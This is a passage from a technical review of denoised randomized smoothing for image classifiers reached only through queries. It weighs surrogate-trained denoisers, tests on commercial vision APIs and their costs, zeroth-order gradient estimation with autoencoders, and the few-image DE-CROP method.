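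More recent research confirms that vision models share only some of their features. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) used 50 dimensions per model to describe how each of 162 models groups 22,248 object pictures. They then scored how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while repeated runs for the same model reached about 0.84. People saw a common object or concept in 80% of the most widely shared dimensions, but no clear pattern in 78% of the least shared. The less shared dimensions contributed as much to a model's grouping of pictures as the more shared ones. A surrogate's gradients will therefore probably mix features that help other classifiers with features that don't.

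Transfer may be weaker when the surrogate and target differ more than in these tests. Salman and colleagues used only convolutional networks as surrogates and frozen classifiers. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) found that layers at similar positions in different models are the most alike, but that strong differences remain. Transformers change their representation of an image more smoothly from layer to layer than convolutional networks do.

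How a classifier was trained may also affect transfer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that brittle features useful to networks trained with labels are of little use to networks trained in other ways. Attacks also transferred poorly between a ResNet-18 trained with labels and one trained contrastively, which means it learned to match altered copies of the same picture. This is consistent with Mahner and colleagues, who found that the dimensions networks widely share mostly represent recognisable objects and concepts. A denoiser that restores visible parts of an object should therefore help almost any classifier, while one that adds brittle patterns may help only networks trained like its surrogate. If training a denoiser from scratch through one surrogate produces more of these brittle patterns, that would explain why denoisers trained this way transferred worst,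 but none of these papers tested the idea on denoisers.

### Does the defender know enough to choose a surrogate?

Zhang and colleagues object that a defender who uses surrogates needs to know the target's type and function, which goes beyond query access. They give the example of a medical system, for which someone without medical knowledge would struggle to choose a suitable surrogate. Making one by copying the target would take a very large number of queries.

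The objection fairly describes Salman and colleagues' experiments, in which the surrogates had the same classes and training images as the target. Their CIFAR-10 results are therefore probably better than a real customer would get with surrogates trained on other data.

But a surrogate may not have to match the target so closely. Liu and colleagues split ImageNet into two sets of 500 classes and trained a classifier and a denoiser on each. Adding the classifier's loss to the denoiser's training raised accuracy on noisy images by 2.1 and 2.2 points for the classes each denoiser was trained on, and by 2.4 and 1.4 points for the other 500. They also put denoisers trained through ImageNet classifiers in front of object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them and were trained on a different dataset. Detection improved in 18 of 20 combinations, and both exceptions involved a detector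 based on VGG-16.

A customer also usually knows what a service does and can see its labels. The type of network is harder to find out, but using varied surrogates reduces the need to know it. Before relying on the denoiser, the customer can test whether it helps by classifying 100 noisy copies of each of 500 labelled pictures, which would take 50,000 queries.

The objection is stronger for specialised images. All of this evidence comes from everyday photographs, so it does not show that a denoiser trained through an ImageNet classifier would preserve the details that matter in a brain scan. A defender with scans but no suitable surrogate could still train on the reconstruction loss. Zhang and colleagues' alternative also requires training images, so it does not help a defender without any. For everyday photographs, a pretrained diffusion model like the one *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised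 Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* builds on can now serve as the denoiser without a surrogate.

Accuracy is a more serious problem for surrogates than missing information, at least on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues estimated gradients from the target's answers alone and reached 36% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, while Salman and colleagues reached 20% with 14 surrogates. Zhang and colleagues did not train a surrogate-based denoiser, so these results come from separate papers with different training setups. Their method also has to query the target throughout training, whereas a denoiser trained through surrogates needs no queries and can be used with many targets.

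## Does the method work on commercial vision services?

Salman and colleagues also tested the method with query-only access to four image-labelling services, from Microsoft (Azure), Google, Amazon (AWS) and Clarifai. On all four, smoothing with a denoiser gave higher certified accuracy than smoothing without one. But the test was small, and it measured whether a service provably keeps its own label, which may be wrong.

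Salman and colleagues tested the services on 100 random images from the ImageNet validation set. They made 100 noisy copies of each image at σ = 0.25, or σ = 0.12 in an appendix, then denoised the copies and sent them to the service. The service returned several labels with confidence scores for each copy, and the highest-scoring label counted as that copy's vote. With 100 votes per image, no certified radius could exceed 0.375 at σ = 0.25, or 0.18 at σ = 0.12.

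At each noise level, they compared a denoiser trained on the reconstruction loss with three STAB+MSE denoisers, each fine-tuned through a different surrogate (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 or ResNet-50). This is a harder test of surrogates than their other ImageNet experiments, in which the surrogate closely resembled the target, because they did not know this target's architecture and its labels differed from ImageNet's.

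### What counted as correct

Each service has its own set of labels, which don't map neatly onto ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The certification script Microsoft released avoids this problem by sending the original image to the service once, without noise or the denoiser, and treating the top label it returns as the true class. A certificate counts as correct if its label matches that one.

Certified accuracy therefore means something different here. If a service labels a picture of an elephant "rock", and the smoothed service also returns "rock" with a certificate, the script records a success. An unsmoothed service would score 100% on clean pictures by definition. These results are not comparable with those for ResNet-50, which Salman and colleagues scored against ImageNet's own labels.

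The scoring can also be too strict. "Elephant", "mammal" and "wildlife" may all be true of one picture, and a little blur could change which of them scores highest. That would split the vote between true labels and shrink or eliminate the certified radius. A vague label such as "outdoor" is probably much more stable under noise. Differences between services may therefore reflect their label sets as much as their robustness. Comparing two denoisers on the same service is safer because the labels are the same.

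### How much the results show

Salman and colleagues plotted certified accuracy against radius. Both types of denoiser beat the same vote without a denoiser. Denoisers trained with STAB+MSE roughly matched or beat those trained with the reconstruction loss on every service, with each surrogate and at both noise levels.

With 100 pictures, a certified accuracy near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±10 points. Testing both denoisers on the same pictures makes the comparison more precise, but a small lead is still weak evidence that one is better. If the two denoisers gave different results on ten pictures and STAB+MSE did better on eight of them, it would lead by six points. Two equally good denoisers would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time.

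The main figure is also biased towards STAB+MSE, because for each service it shows the best of the three surrogates' curves next to the single curve for the reconstruction loss. If two equally good denoisers disagreed on about a tenth of the pictures, picking the best of three would add roughly two points by chance.

The appendix is better evidence because it plots all three surrogates separately. Salman and colleagues report that STAB+MSE did at least roughly as well as reconstruction training alone in all 24 comparisons, which covered four services, three surrogates and two noise levels. The comparisons are far from independent, because they share the same 100 pictures and reuse the same reconstruction-trained denoisers. Still, they suggest that fine-tuning through an ImageNet network is safe for a service of unknown design and sometimes helps. The evidence is weaker for a customer whose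 pictures are unlike ImageNet's, because all the denoisers were trained on ImageNet.

Salman and colleagues also compared 100 votes per image with 1,000 on Azure, using the reconstruction-trained denoiser, and found that certified accuracy was higher with 1,000. Most of this gain comes from the statistics of CERTIFY, which are the same for any service. A label needs at least 66 of 100 votes to get any certificate, but only about 550 of 1,000.

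### The price of a certificate

Each vote requires a paid query. Azure charges per 1,000 transactions and meters each feature separately, according to Turbo360, a guide to cloud costs. SpotSaaS's *Microsoft Computer Vision API Pricing Plans & Top Alternatives in 2025* lists a starting price of $1 for the tier that includes tagging. Together these imply about a tenth of a cent per labelled picture, though both are third-party listings. A forum answer in *Confused as to what counts as 1 transaction for computer vision API* gives the same counting rule, so a request for tags, faces and adult content counts as three transactions. Requesting only tags avoids paying for features the vote doesn't use.

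The table shows the cost of certifying one picture at that price. The first row follows the example command in Salman's instructions for the code, *Certify online Vision API* (2020), which uses 20 queries to choose the candidate label and 100 to certify it. The second uses the script's default settings, and the third uses the settings from the main ImageNet experiments. The last two columns assume σ = 0.25.

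| Votes | Queries, including choice of candidate | Cost per picture | Radius if 90% of votes agree | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | $0.12 | 0.19 | 0.375 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | $1.10 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | $10.10 | 0.31 | 0.80 |

An ordinary label costs $0.001, and even the cheapest certificate costs 120 times as much. When 90% of the votes agree, going from the first row to the second increases the radius by almost half, which looks worthwhile for a picture that matters. Going from the second row to the third costs another $9 and increases the radius by about a tenth.

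The free tier also covers few certificates. Microsoft's *Azure AI Services*, a price page for its Chinese cloud, lists 5,000 free transactions a month at up to 20 a minute. That is enough for 41 of the certificates that need the fewest transactions, at six minutes each. One certificate from 10,000 votes would use more than two months' allowance.

A certificate from 100,000 votes would cost a customer about $100, but a provider pays only for the computing time. Cohen and colleagues produced such a certificate in under two minutes.

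A customer can save money by taking a vote without computing a radius, but then they won't know whether an answer is protected. A picture may already be perturbed when the customer receives it, but if its certified radius is R, the smoothed service would have given the same label to any original less than R away. To have that assurance for every picture, the customer must pay to certify each one.

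One NeurIPS reviewer doubted that the method was practical for cloud services, because certified defences usually achieve lower robust accuracy than adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images. Salman and colleagues replied that adversarial training provides no proof of robustness and requires changing the classifier, which a customer cannot do. But they accepted that their method inherits any practical problems of randomized smoothing, including the number of votes, which matters most for the customers they hoped to help. In the account for general readers, Salman calls the work "only a starting point".

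### What can change on a live service

The theorem assumes the classifier is a fixed function, but a company can replace the model behind a service without telling its customers. Old certificates then apply to a model the service no longer uses.

The remaining protection depends on how often the old and new models disagree. If they give different labels to at most a share ε of a picture's denoised copies, the leading label's probability can fall by at most ε, so the radius is still at least σΦ⁻¹(p − ε), where p is the original lower bound on that probability. When all 100 copies get the same label, p is 0.933 and the radius is 0.375 at σ = 0.25. The guaranteed radius falls to 0.30 if ε is 0.05, and no guarantee remains if ε is 0.44. The customer cannot learn ε without sending new queries, and could certify the picture again for the same money. The existing denoiser may also work less well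 with the new model.

If the service updates its model during a vote, the resulting certificate may hold for neither the old model nor the new one. For example, if half the votes come from each model, the count estimates the average of their two probabilities.

Salman and colleagues saved the services' replies, and their code can recompute the certificates from these logs without new queries. This makes the 2020 experiment easy to check, but the certificates apply only to the services as they were then. Microsoft will retire Azure's Image Analysis API on September 25, 2028, after which calls to it will fail. In a January 2026 forum answer, in *Is Azure Computer Vision v3.2 READ API being retired in 2028*, a Microsoft moderator confirmed the date and wrote that the company expects customers to move to newer Azure vision products, which would need new certificates.

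The theorem still holds if a service returns different labels for the same picture, as long as each query draws its randomness independently and the probabilities stay fixed. A service that sends each query at random to one of two models meets this condition. The condition fails if the service assigns a customer to one model for an hour, because all the votes in that hour then depend on a single draw. The certificate would apply only to that model, and the next picture might go to the other one.

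A service may return no label for a blurred copy of the picture, or a request may time out. Khilji and colleagues showed that dropping such copies can invalidate the certificate, so the customer should count "no answer" as another class. Retrying is safe after a network failure unrelated to the picture, but not when the service has rejected the picture because of its content.

Even on a service that never changes, with 100 votes the method can certify only changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.375, and many ordinary edits are far larger. Raising every value in a 224 × 224 picture by 5% of the full range is a change of length about 19, and turning a black square of 20 × 20 pixels white is a change of about 35. A person would still recognise the elephant after either edit, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that the label would stay the same.

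### Is one norm too narrow?

The NeurIPS reviewers raised this limit too. According to the meta-review, which summarises their discussion, one of their two key concerns was that assuming a specific kind of norm bound is "overly limiting". A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the pixel values, while the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The paper claims robustness to ℓp attacks, a family that includes ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but reports certified results only for ℓ2.

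Salman and colleagues replied that their method can in theory handle any threat that randomized smoothing can, including ℓ1, ℓ∞ and Wasserstein perturbations (the last are measured by how far brightness moves across a picture). The defender would change the noise and train the denoiser to remove it. For ℓ1, the defender would use Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise.

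The reviewer who had asked which attacks the method could handle was not satisfied with the reply, and wrote that training for each category of noise could limit practical use. The reviewer added that Salman and colleagues had not explained how well a denoiser trained on Gaussian noise would work on Laplace noise. The certificates would remain valid in that case, but Salman and colleagues did not measure how much accuracy would be lost.

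Retraining is probably a smaller burden than voting, because the defender trains a denoiser only once for each type and level of noise but pays for a vote on every picture. A customer who wants certificates from both Gaussian and Laplace noise has to run two votes per picture, which doubles the bill. The two smoothed classifiers may also return different labels.

A Gaussian certificate already gives a customer some ℓ1 protection. A perturbation's ℓ2 length never exceeds its ℓ1 length, so a certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 0.375 also covers every perturbation with an ℓ1 length below 0.375. Laplace noise might give a larger ℓ1 radius.

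The objection is much stronger for ℓ∞. Another reviewer noted that for norms other than ℓ1 and ℓ2, the radius smoothing can certify depends on the number of pixels. An ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d for a picture with d pixel values. With d = 150,528, an ℓ2 radius of 0.375 protects against changing every value by about a quarter of one level, which is too small a change for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. The reviewer describes the dependence on dimension as intrinsic, so retraining the denoiser for another kind of noise would not remove it.

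## Can the denoiser be trained from queries alone?

A defender without a surrogate can estimate the classifier's gradient from its outputs and train the denoiser on the estimate. Zhang and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 and certified 35.5% of pictures at radius 0.5, compared with 30.2% when they reran the 2020 method with full access to the classifier. The gain came from an autoencoder they added, since true gradients did even better with the same autoencoder. Training took almost six billion queries, calculated from their settings.

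### Slopes from differences

If one input of a function is raised slightly, the change in the output divided by the size of the step approximates the slope for that input. For example, if the loss is 1.200 at the current point and 1.203 after raising one number by 0.005, the slope for that number is about 0.6. Optimisation methods that work this way are called zeroth-order because they use only the function's values, not its derivatives.

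Two estimates are standard. Suppose the loss ℓ depends on a list w of d numbers. The coordinate-wise estimate changes one number at a time,

ĝ = Σᵢ [(ℓ(w + μeᵢ) − ℓ(w))/μ] eᵢ,

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and μ is the step size. It takes d queries, plus one at w itself. The random-direction estimate moves all the numbers at once, along q random directions u of length 1, and averages the results:

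ĝ = (1/q) Σⱼ (d/μ)(ℓ(w + μuⱼ) − ℓ(w)) uⱼ.

The factor d is there because the gradient's component along a random direction has, on average, only 1/d of the gradient's squared length. Zhang and colleagues set μ to 0.005 for both estimates. A smaller step approximates the true slope better, but Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* that if the step is too small, noise in the system can dominate the difference between function values.

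### Why 3,072 pixel values are too many

The defender owns the denoiser and can differentiate it exactly, so the defender only needs to estimate the gradient of the loss with respect to the denoised image. For CIFAR-10, this gradient has d = 3,072 components, which is far fewer than the roughly half a million weights in DnCNN but still too many for either method.

With random directions, the estimate is mostly noise. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) derives the variance for a single direction as d − 1 times the squared length of the true gradient, even if the slope along that direction is exact. Averaging over q independent directions divides this by q. With 192 directions, the expected squared error is 3,071/192, or about 16, times the squared length of the true gradient, so the true gradient makes up about 6% of the estimate's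 expected squared length.

The coordinate-wise estimate is nearly exact, but it takes 3,072 queries per picture at every training step, or 92 billion queries over 50,000 pictures and 600 epochs.

A defender who can make d queries is better off using them to estimate the gradient along each coordinate than along random directions. With d random directions, the error would still be about as large as the gradient itself, because the directions partly overlap and leave other parts of the space uncovered.

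Zhang and colleagues tried the direct approach with 192 random directions per image. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 5.1%, about half what a denoiser would get by always returning a grey image.

### Shrinking the problem to 192 numbers

They solved this by putting an autoencoder between the denoiser and the classifier. Its encoder compresses a picture into a vector z of 192 numbers, and its decoder expands z back into a picture. Training has these steps.

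1. Train the encoder and decoder together on clean pictures, using the reconstruction loss. This needs no queries.
2. Freeze the decoder and treat it as part of the classifier. The combined black box takes 192 numbers and returns the classifier's output.
3. Run a noisy picture through the denoiser and the encoder to get z.
4. Decode z and query the classifier to get the stability loss. Then raise each of the 192 numbers in turn by 0.005, decode again and query again.
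5. Collect the 192 slopes in a vector a.
6. Hold a fixed, and use ordinary backpropagation to compute the gradient of aᵀz with respect to the weights of the denoiser and encoder. Update those weights.

Step 6 works because of the chain rule. If J_z is the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to the trainable weights θ, the gradient of the loss with respect to θ is J_zᵀa. This is also the gradient of aᵀz when a is held constant, so ordinary training software can compute it without storing the large matrix J_z. For example, if z has two components and a is (0.3, −0.1), then aᵀz is 0.3z₁ − 0.1z₂. It can be reduced by lowering z₁ or raising z₂, and either change also reduces the loss.

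With only 192 numbers to estimate, random directions also give a much more accurate estimate of the gradient. At 192 queries, the expected squared error falls from 16 times the gradient's squared length to about 1 times. The same number of queries is enough for the coordinate-wise estimate, which is nearly exact.

The autoencoder stays in place after training, so the vote counts the classifier's predictions on images that have passed through the denoiser, encoder and decoder. Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to this longer chain just as it does to a denoiser alone.

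### CIFAR-10 results

The table gives percentages for a ResNet-110 from Zhang and colleagues' experiments, with the number of queries per gradient estimate where they used queries.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access, no autoencoder | 71.8 | 51.7 | 30.2 | 11.9 |
| Full access, autoencoder | 76.0 | 59.1 | 38.5 | 18.2 |
| 192 random directions, no autoencoder | 44.8 | 19.2 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
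| 20 random directions, autoencoder | 42.7 | 29.6 | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| 192 random directions, autoencoder | 63.1 | 45.7 | 27.8 | 10.9 |
| 192 coordinates, autoencoder | 72.2 | 54.9 | 35.5 | 16.4 |
| Gaussian-noise training | 76.4 | 60.6 | 41.2 | 21.1 |

The second row separates the effect of the autoencoder from that of the queries. At radius 0.5, adding the autoencoder raised certified accuracy by 8.3 points with true gradients, and replacing those gradients with estimates lowered it by 3.0 points. With a VGG-16 classifier, the replacement lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, from 34.6% to 34.4%. On CIFAR-10, estimated gradients are almost as good as true ones once the dimension is small enough.

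Zhang and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder helps by acting as an extra smoothing step. Another of their experiments supports the idea that the bottleneck itself accounts for much of the gain. With full access, they froze the whole autoencoder and trained only the denoiser, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was still 35.7%, compared with 30.2% without an autoencoder. Training the encoder as well raised it to 38.5%. An autoencoder trained only on clean images can probably encode little leftover noise in its 192 numbers.

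The 30.2% is also a weak full-access baseline, since Salman and colleagues probably used more noise to get their 41%. Zhang and colleagues almost certainly used σ = 0.25, although they give the variance of their noise as 0.25, which would make σ 0.50. Their noise-trained classifier has a standard accuracy of 76%, close to Salman and colleagues' 77% at σ = 0.25 and far from the latter's 65% at σ = 0.50.

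### Larger pictures lose more

Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on STL-10, a set of 96 × 96 photographs, and on ten classes of ImageNet, because they lacked the computing power for all 1,000. The table shows certified accuracy at radius 0.5, with coordinate-wise estimates in the last column.

| Dataset | Pixel values | Length of z | Full access, no autoencoder | Full access, autoencoder | Queries, autoencoder |
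|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 192 | 30.2 | 38.5 | 35.5 |
| STL-10 | 27,648 | 576 | 21.6 | 34.9 | 26.7 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 150,528 | 1,152 | 68.9 | 53.6 | 43.1 |

On ImageNet, the autoencoder lowers accuracy because it compresses about 130 pixel values into each number in z. Even with true gradients, certified accuracy falls by 15 points and standard accuracy falls from 89% to 71%. Estimating the gradients lowers certified accuracy by another 10 points at radius 0.5. A longer z would preserve more of the image, but each additional number adds a query to every gradient estimate.

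In *DeepZero* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), several of the same researchers dropped the autoencoder and estimated slopes for the denoiser's weights instead of for the pixels. They first trained a DnCNN on the reconstruction loss, then used these estimates to fine-tune only its last layer, because a pruning method that ranks weights by how much they matter to training kept almost nothing outside the first and last layers. In the standard DnCNN, the last layer has 1,728 weights, about 1% of the number of pixel values in an ImageNet picture.

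With the same ten classes and 1,152 queries per gradient estimate, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 43.1% to 61.8%, and standard accuracy rose from 63.6% to 86.0%. The older autoencoder design had reached only 53.6% certified accuracy even with perfect gradients, so better gradient estimates could not have raised it to 61.8%.

Chen and colleagues give no result for the denoiser before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the queries contributed to the 61.8%. On the full ImageNet, Salman and colleagues' denoisers trained only to restore pixels scored fairly close to the fine-tuned ones. The reconstruction stage, which uses no queries, may account for most of the score here too.

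### Does a head start help?

*DeepZero* started from a denoiser pretrained to reconstruct pixels, although Zhang and colleagues had found that such pretraining lowered both standard and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with the autoencoder, training the denoiser from scratch gave 72.2% standard accuracy and 35.5% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 59.7% and 26.3% when the denoiser was first trained for 90 epochs on the reconstruction loss.

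Their explanation is that the pretrained denoiser sits in a poor local optimum, a point where every small change to the weights raises the loss even though much better weights exist elsewhere. A simpler possibility is that fine-tuning hardly changed the weights. It began at a learning rate of 0.00001 and cut it tenfold every 40 epochs, while training from scratch began at 0.001 and ran three times as long. Fine-tuning a pretrained denoiser at the higher rate would decide between the two explanations, but nobody has published that run.

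### Almost six billion queries

For one CIFAR-10 denoiser at one noise level, the coordinate-wise method needs

50,000 pictures × 192 queries × 600 epochs = 5.76 billion queries,

not counting the one at the starting point of each estimate. That is as many as 570,000 certificates take at Salman and colleagues' settings. At a tenth of a cent per query, the price that listings for Microsoft's vision service imply, a customer would pay about $5.8 million. A service that answered 100 requests a second would need 22 months.

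The method is practical only when the classifier runs on a nearby machine. Zhang and colleagues ran theirs on the same graphics card as the denoiser, and an epoch still took about 29 minutes, compared with about one minute for the full-access method. At 29 minutes per epoch, 600 epochs take about 12 days.

The denoiser can be trained with fewer queries, but its certified accuracy falls. Using 20 random directions would reduce the total to 600 million queries but lower certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 17.9%, below the 20% that Salman and colleagues reached with surrogates and no queries. Halving z to 96 numbers looks more promising. It would halve the number of queries, and it lowered certified accuracy by only 1.4 points in training with full access to the classifier. However, Zhang and colleagues did not train that version from queries.

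The number of queries also weakens their case against surrogates, which is that copying the target would take too many queries. A defender could train a copy by querying the target once per training picture in each epoch, with fresh noise each time. Over 600 epochs, that would take 30 million queries, less than 1% of the total above, and the copy could then supply gradients without further queries to the target. Related defences have used copies. *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes building a copy by querying the target, then training a network to clean pictures through the copy. In *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense* (2024), the defender builds a copy and applies randomized smoothing to it, so the certificate covers the copy's answers, not the original service's. Neither design directly tests a copied surrogate in denoised smoothing.

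An owner who wants to keep the model's weights private could train the denoiser in-house with real gradients in a few hours and give it to the defender. This would be easier than answering billions of the defender's queries.

### Labels are not enough

Both estimates rely on measuring tiny changes in the loss, so the classifier has to return confidence scores. Moving one number by 0.005 almost never changes the top label. If the defender could see only labels, nearly every difference would be zero, and the denoiser would learn nothing from those queries.

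Rounding the scores also distorts the estimated slope. Suppose the target class has a probability of 0.7000 and the true slope of the loss is 0.1. One step lowers the probability to 0.69965, but a service that rounds to two decimals reports 0.70 both times, so the estimated slope is zero. If a step crosses a rounding boundary, the reported score drops from 0.70 to 0.69 and the estimate jumps to 2.9, almost 30 times too large. A bigger step would reduce the effect of rounding but approximate the local slope less accurately.

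Zhang and colleagues say only that the defender has access to inputs and predicted outputs. But their loss is a cross-entropy, and estimating its gradient appears to require the classifier's probabilities. Commercial services return scores, but often for only a few labels, and the target label can drop off the list when the image changes. Training through surrogate classifiers avoids this problem because it requires no queries.

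### A U-Net denoiser with more losses

Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser*, replaced DnCNN with a U-Net, the design Liao and colleagues had used against adversarial perturbations. They trained it with and without an autoencoder, and state that they use the classifier's softmax probabilities. Their formula steps in both directions along each coordinate, which doubles the queries to 384 per picture, or 11.5 billion over 600 epochs. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent, including their own runs of earlier methods.

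| Training | Standard accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues' method, surrogate | 74.9 | 44.6 | 18.2 | 14.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method, coordinates | 70.9 | 53.5 | 33.2 | 12.5 |
| U-Net, random directions, no autoencoder | 77.9 | 58.9 | 38.3 | 21.9 |
| U-Net, coordinates, autoencoder | 79.9 | 61.3 | 42.9 | 23.2 |
| U-Net, full access, autoencoder | 80.0 | 63.2 | 49.2 | 35.8 |

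The top two rows compare surrogates and queries within one paper. Using queries gives 15 points more certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 4 points less standard accuracy. But certified accuracy in the surrogate row falls oddly, by 26 points between radii 0.25 and 0.5 and by only 4 after that. The row's certified accuracies are all within two points of the 45, 20 and 15% in Salman and colleagues' 2020 paper, which are the best results across several noise levels. The system that reached 15% in that paper had a standard accuracy of 21%. The surrogate row may therefore mix different systems, in which case its figure at radius 0.75 can't be fairly compared with the others.

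The extra losses seem to have helped more than the U-Net named in the paper's title. Verma and colleagues added two terms to the cross-entropy. One rewards similar output scores for the clean and denoised versions of a picture. The other, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the classifier's features for a set of clean pictures with those for the denoised set. With cross-entropy alone, their system certified 36.0% at radius 0.5, only 2.8 points above their run of Zhang and colleagues' method and half a point above the figure Zhang and colleagues published. Adding both terms raised it to 42.9%. A customer can't access the classifier's inner layers, so they would have to compute these "features" from whatever scores the service returns.

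The third row is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues got 5.1% at radius 0.5 using random directions over all 3,072 pixel values, and the U-Net reached 38.3% with the same number of queries. Verma and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower variance in the gradient estimates, which they measured at 0.00010 for the U-Net and 0.00032 for DnCNN. But lower variance doesn't show that the estimates were more accurate, because variance also shrinks when the gradient itself is small, as it is for a denoiser that already works well. The error relative to the true gradient depends only on the number of dimensions and directions, which were the same for both denoisers.

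Some of the other results look wrong. More queries should give better gradients, but at radius 0.75 the U-Net with an autoencoder had a certified accuracy of 30.2% with both 20 and 100 queries, and only 23.2% with 192. Its standard accuracy did rise, from 63.6% to 76.3% to 79.9%. The paper also labels the runs with 20 and 100 queries "coordinate-wise", although estimating 192 numbers that way takes at least 192 queries. It reports no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of the drop in certified accuracy is due to chance.

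The results at higher noise are stranger. At radius 0.75, certified accuracy fell from 23.2% at σ = 0.25 to 13.6% at σ = 0.50 and 4.3% at σ = 1.00, whereas Cohen and colleagues found that it rose between σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.50. At σ = 1.00, the U-Net's certified accuracy also dropped from 22.5% at radius 0.5 to 4.3% at radius 0.75, even though the required share of votes rises only from about 69% to 77%. Until someone reproduces these numbers, Zhang and colleagues' 35.5% is the safer estimate of what queries can achieve on CIFAR-10.

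One of Verma and colleagues' tests still helps in choosing between queries and surrogates, because surrogates may transfer less well to a classifier whose design differs from theirs, while training from queries doesn't assume a particular design. In that test, the U-Net system certified 43.9% at radius 0.5 with a vision transformer as the frozen classifier, about the same as with the ResNet.

### Where the research went

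No newer denoiser trained from queries alone seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. According to *Position* (Liu, Lang and colleagues, 2026), zeroth-order research shifted after 2023 towards fine-tuning large pretrained models. These researchers usually have the weights and use only forward passes to save memory. Their queries take computing time but carry no fee, so the field has had less reason to reduce them. In a table of ten recent papers, Liu, Lang and colleagues credit only one with properly weighing lower variance against the queries it takes, and another with doing so in part.

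They argue that the number of queries should grow more slowly than the number of dimensions, and recommend searching in a small subspace chosen to contain most of the useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues' decoder is a learned version of the same idea. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, the number of pixel values grew 49-fold while the number of queries per gradient estimate grew only sixfold. Compression made this possible, but it also discarded much of the information needed for classification.

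## Can the denoiser be trained on only a few images?

The denoisers described so far learned from large training sets, usually the classifier's own. *DE-CROP* (Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty, 2022) addresses the case where a defender has the classifier but only a few of its training images, because the rest are proprietary or too costly to send. A denoiser trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images with Salman and colleagues' stability loss gave a standard accuracy of only 20.6%. DE-CROP raised this to 57.6% by adding synthetic images and three more loss terms, but certified accuracy remained low beyond small radii.

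### What goes wrong with 500 pictures

Nayak and colleagues trained a DnCNN denoiser on 500 images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, with the classes equally represented. They trained it for 600 epochs at noise level σ = 0.25, backpropagating through a frozen ResNet-110 classifier that had been trained on all 50,000 images. Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 4.6%, less than a tenth of what Zhang and colleagues reported using the whole training set.

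Nayak and colleagues blame overfitting, meaning that the denoiser adapts to its training pictures and works poorly on new ones. They first tried standard remedies: weight decay, which penalises large weights through their absolute values (L1) or squares (L2); augmentation, which alters the training pictures at random; mixup, which blends two pictures; and cutmix, which pastes a patch of one picture onto another. The table gives percentages. Every row from light augmentation down also uses L2 weight decay.

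| Remedy | Standard accuracy | Certified, radius 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6 | 4.6 |
| L1 weight decay | 22.6 | 5.8 |
| L2 weight decay | 27.8 | 7.8 |
| Light augmentation (crops and horizontal flips) | 29.8 | 9.2 |
| Medium augmentation (one random change from a longer list) | 26.4 | 7.4 |
| Heavy augmentation (all changes on the list, in sequence) | 21.0 | 3.0 |
| Mixup | 24.2 | 5.4 |
| Cutmix | 19.8 | 3.2 |

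They explain the lower rows by saying that the classifier mislabels heavily altered pictures, so its gradients train the denoiser incorrectly. The small gain from light augmentation could be chance. All the scores are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests there were 500 test pictures, so a difference of two points would be ten pictures.

Weight decay helped, which supports the overfitting explanation, but the denoiser may also have had too little training. Training on 500 pictures for 600 epochs gives it 300,000 noisy examples, 1% of the 30 million in a run on the full set. Accuracy on the 500 training pictures would help separate the two causes, but Nayak and colleagues report only test results.

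They also started from the stability loss, which is probably the loss hurt most by scarce data because it gets only one label from each image. Training on reconstruction first, as in STAB+MSE, might have given a much stronger baseline, but they did not report that comparison.

### Two synthetic pictures for each real one

DE-CROP makes two new pictures from each original x before training the denoiser.

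1. An adversarial attack changes the pixels slightly until the classifier's label flips. The result, x_b, is a boundary sample, because it usually lies just across the border between two classes. To a person, it still shows the original object.
2. The defender mixes the classifier's logits z for the two pictures, z_mix = λz(x) + (1 − λ)z(x_b), where λ is between 0 and 1.
3. Starting from x, gradient descent adjusts the pixels until the classifier's logits are close to z_mix. This gives the interpolated sample, x_int.

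For example, suppose the logits are (4, 1, 0) for the original and (2, 3, 0) for the boundary sample. With λ = 0.5, the target is (3, 2, 0), so the first class still scores highest, but by a smaller margin. DE-CROP blends logits and then finds a picture near the original that produces them, whereas Mixup blends the pixels of two pictures, which often gives an unnatural double image.

The classifier never changes, so the defender makes these pictures only once. Certified accuracy varied little with λ, and making two or five interpolated samples per original did no better than making one. The choice of attack also mattered little, with three attacks giving certified accuracies between 26.4% and 29.2% at radius 0.25.

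### Three additions to the stability loss

The full loss is

L = L_STAB − 4L_cos + 4L_MMD + L_disc.

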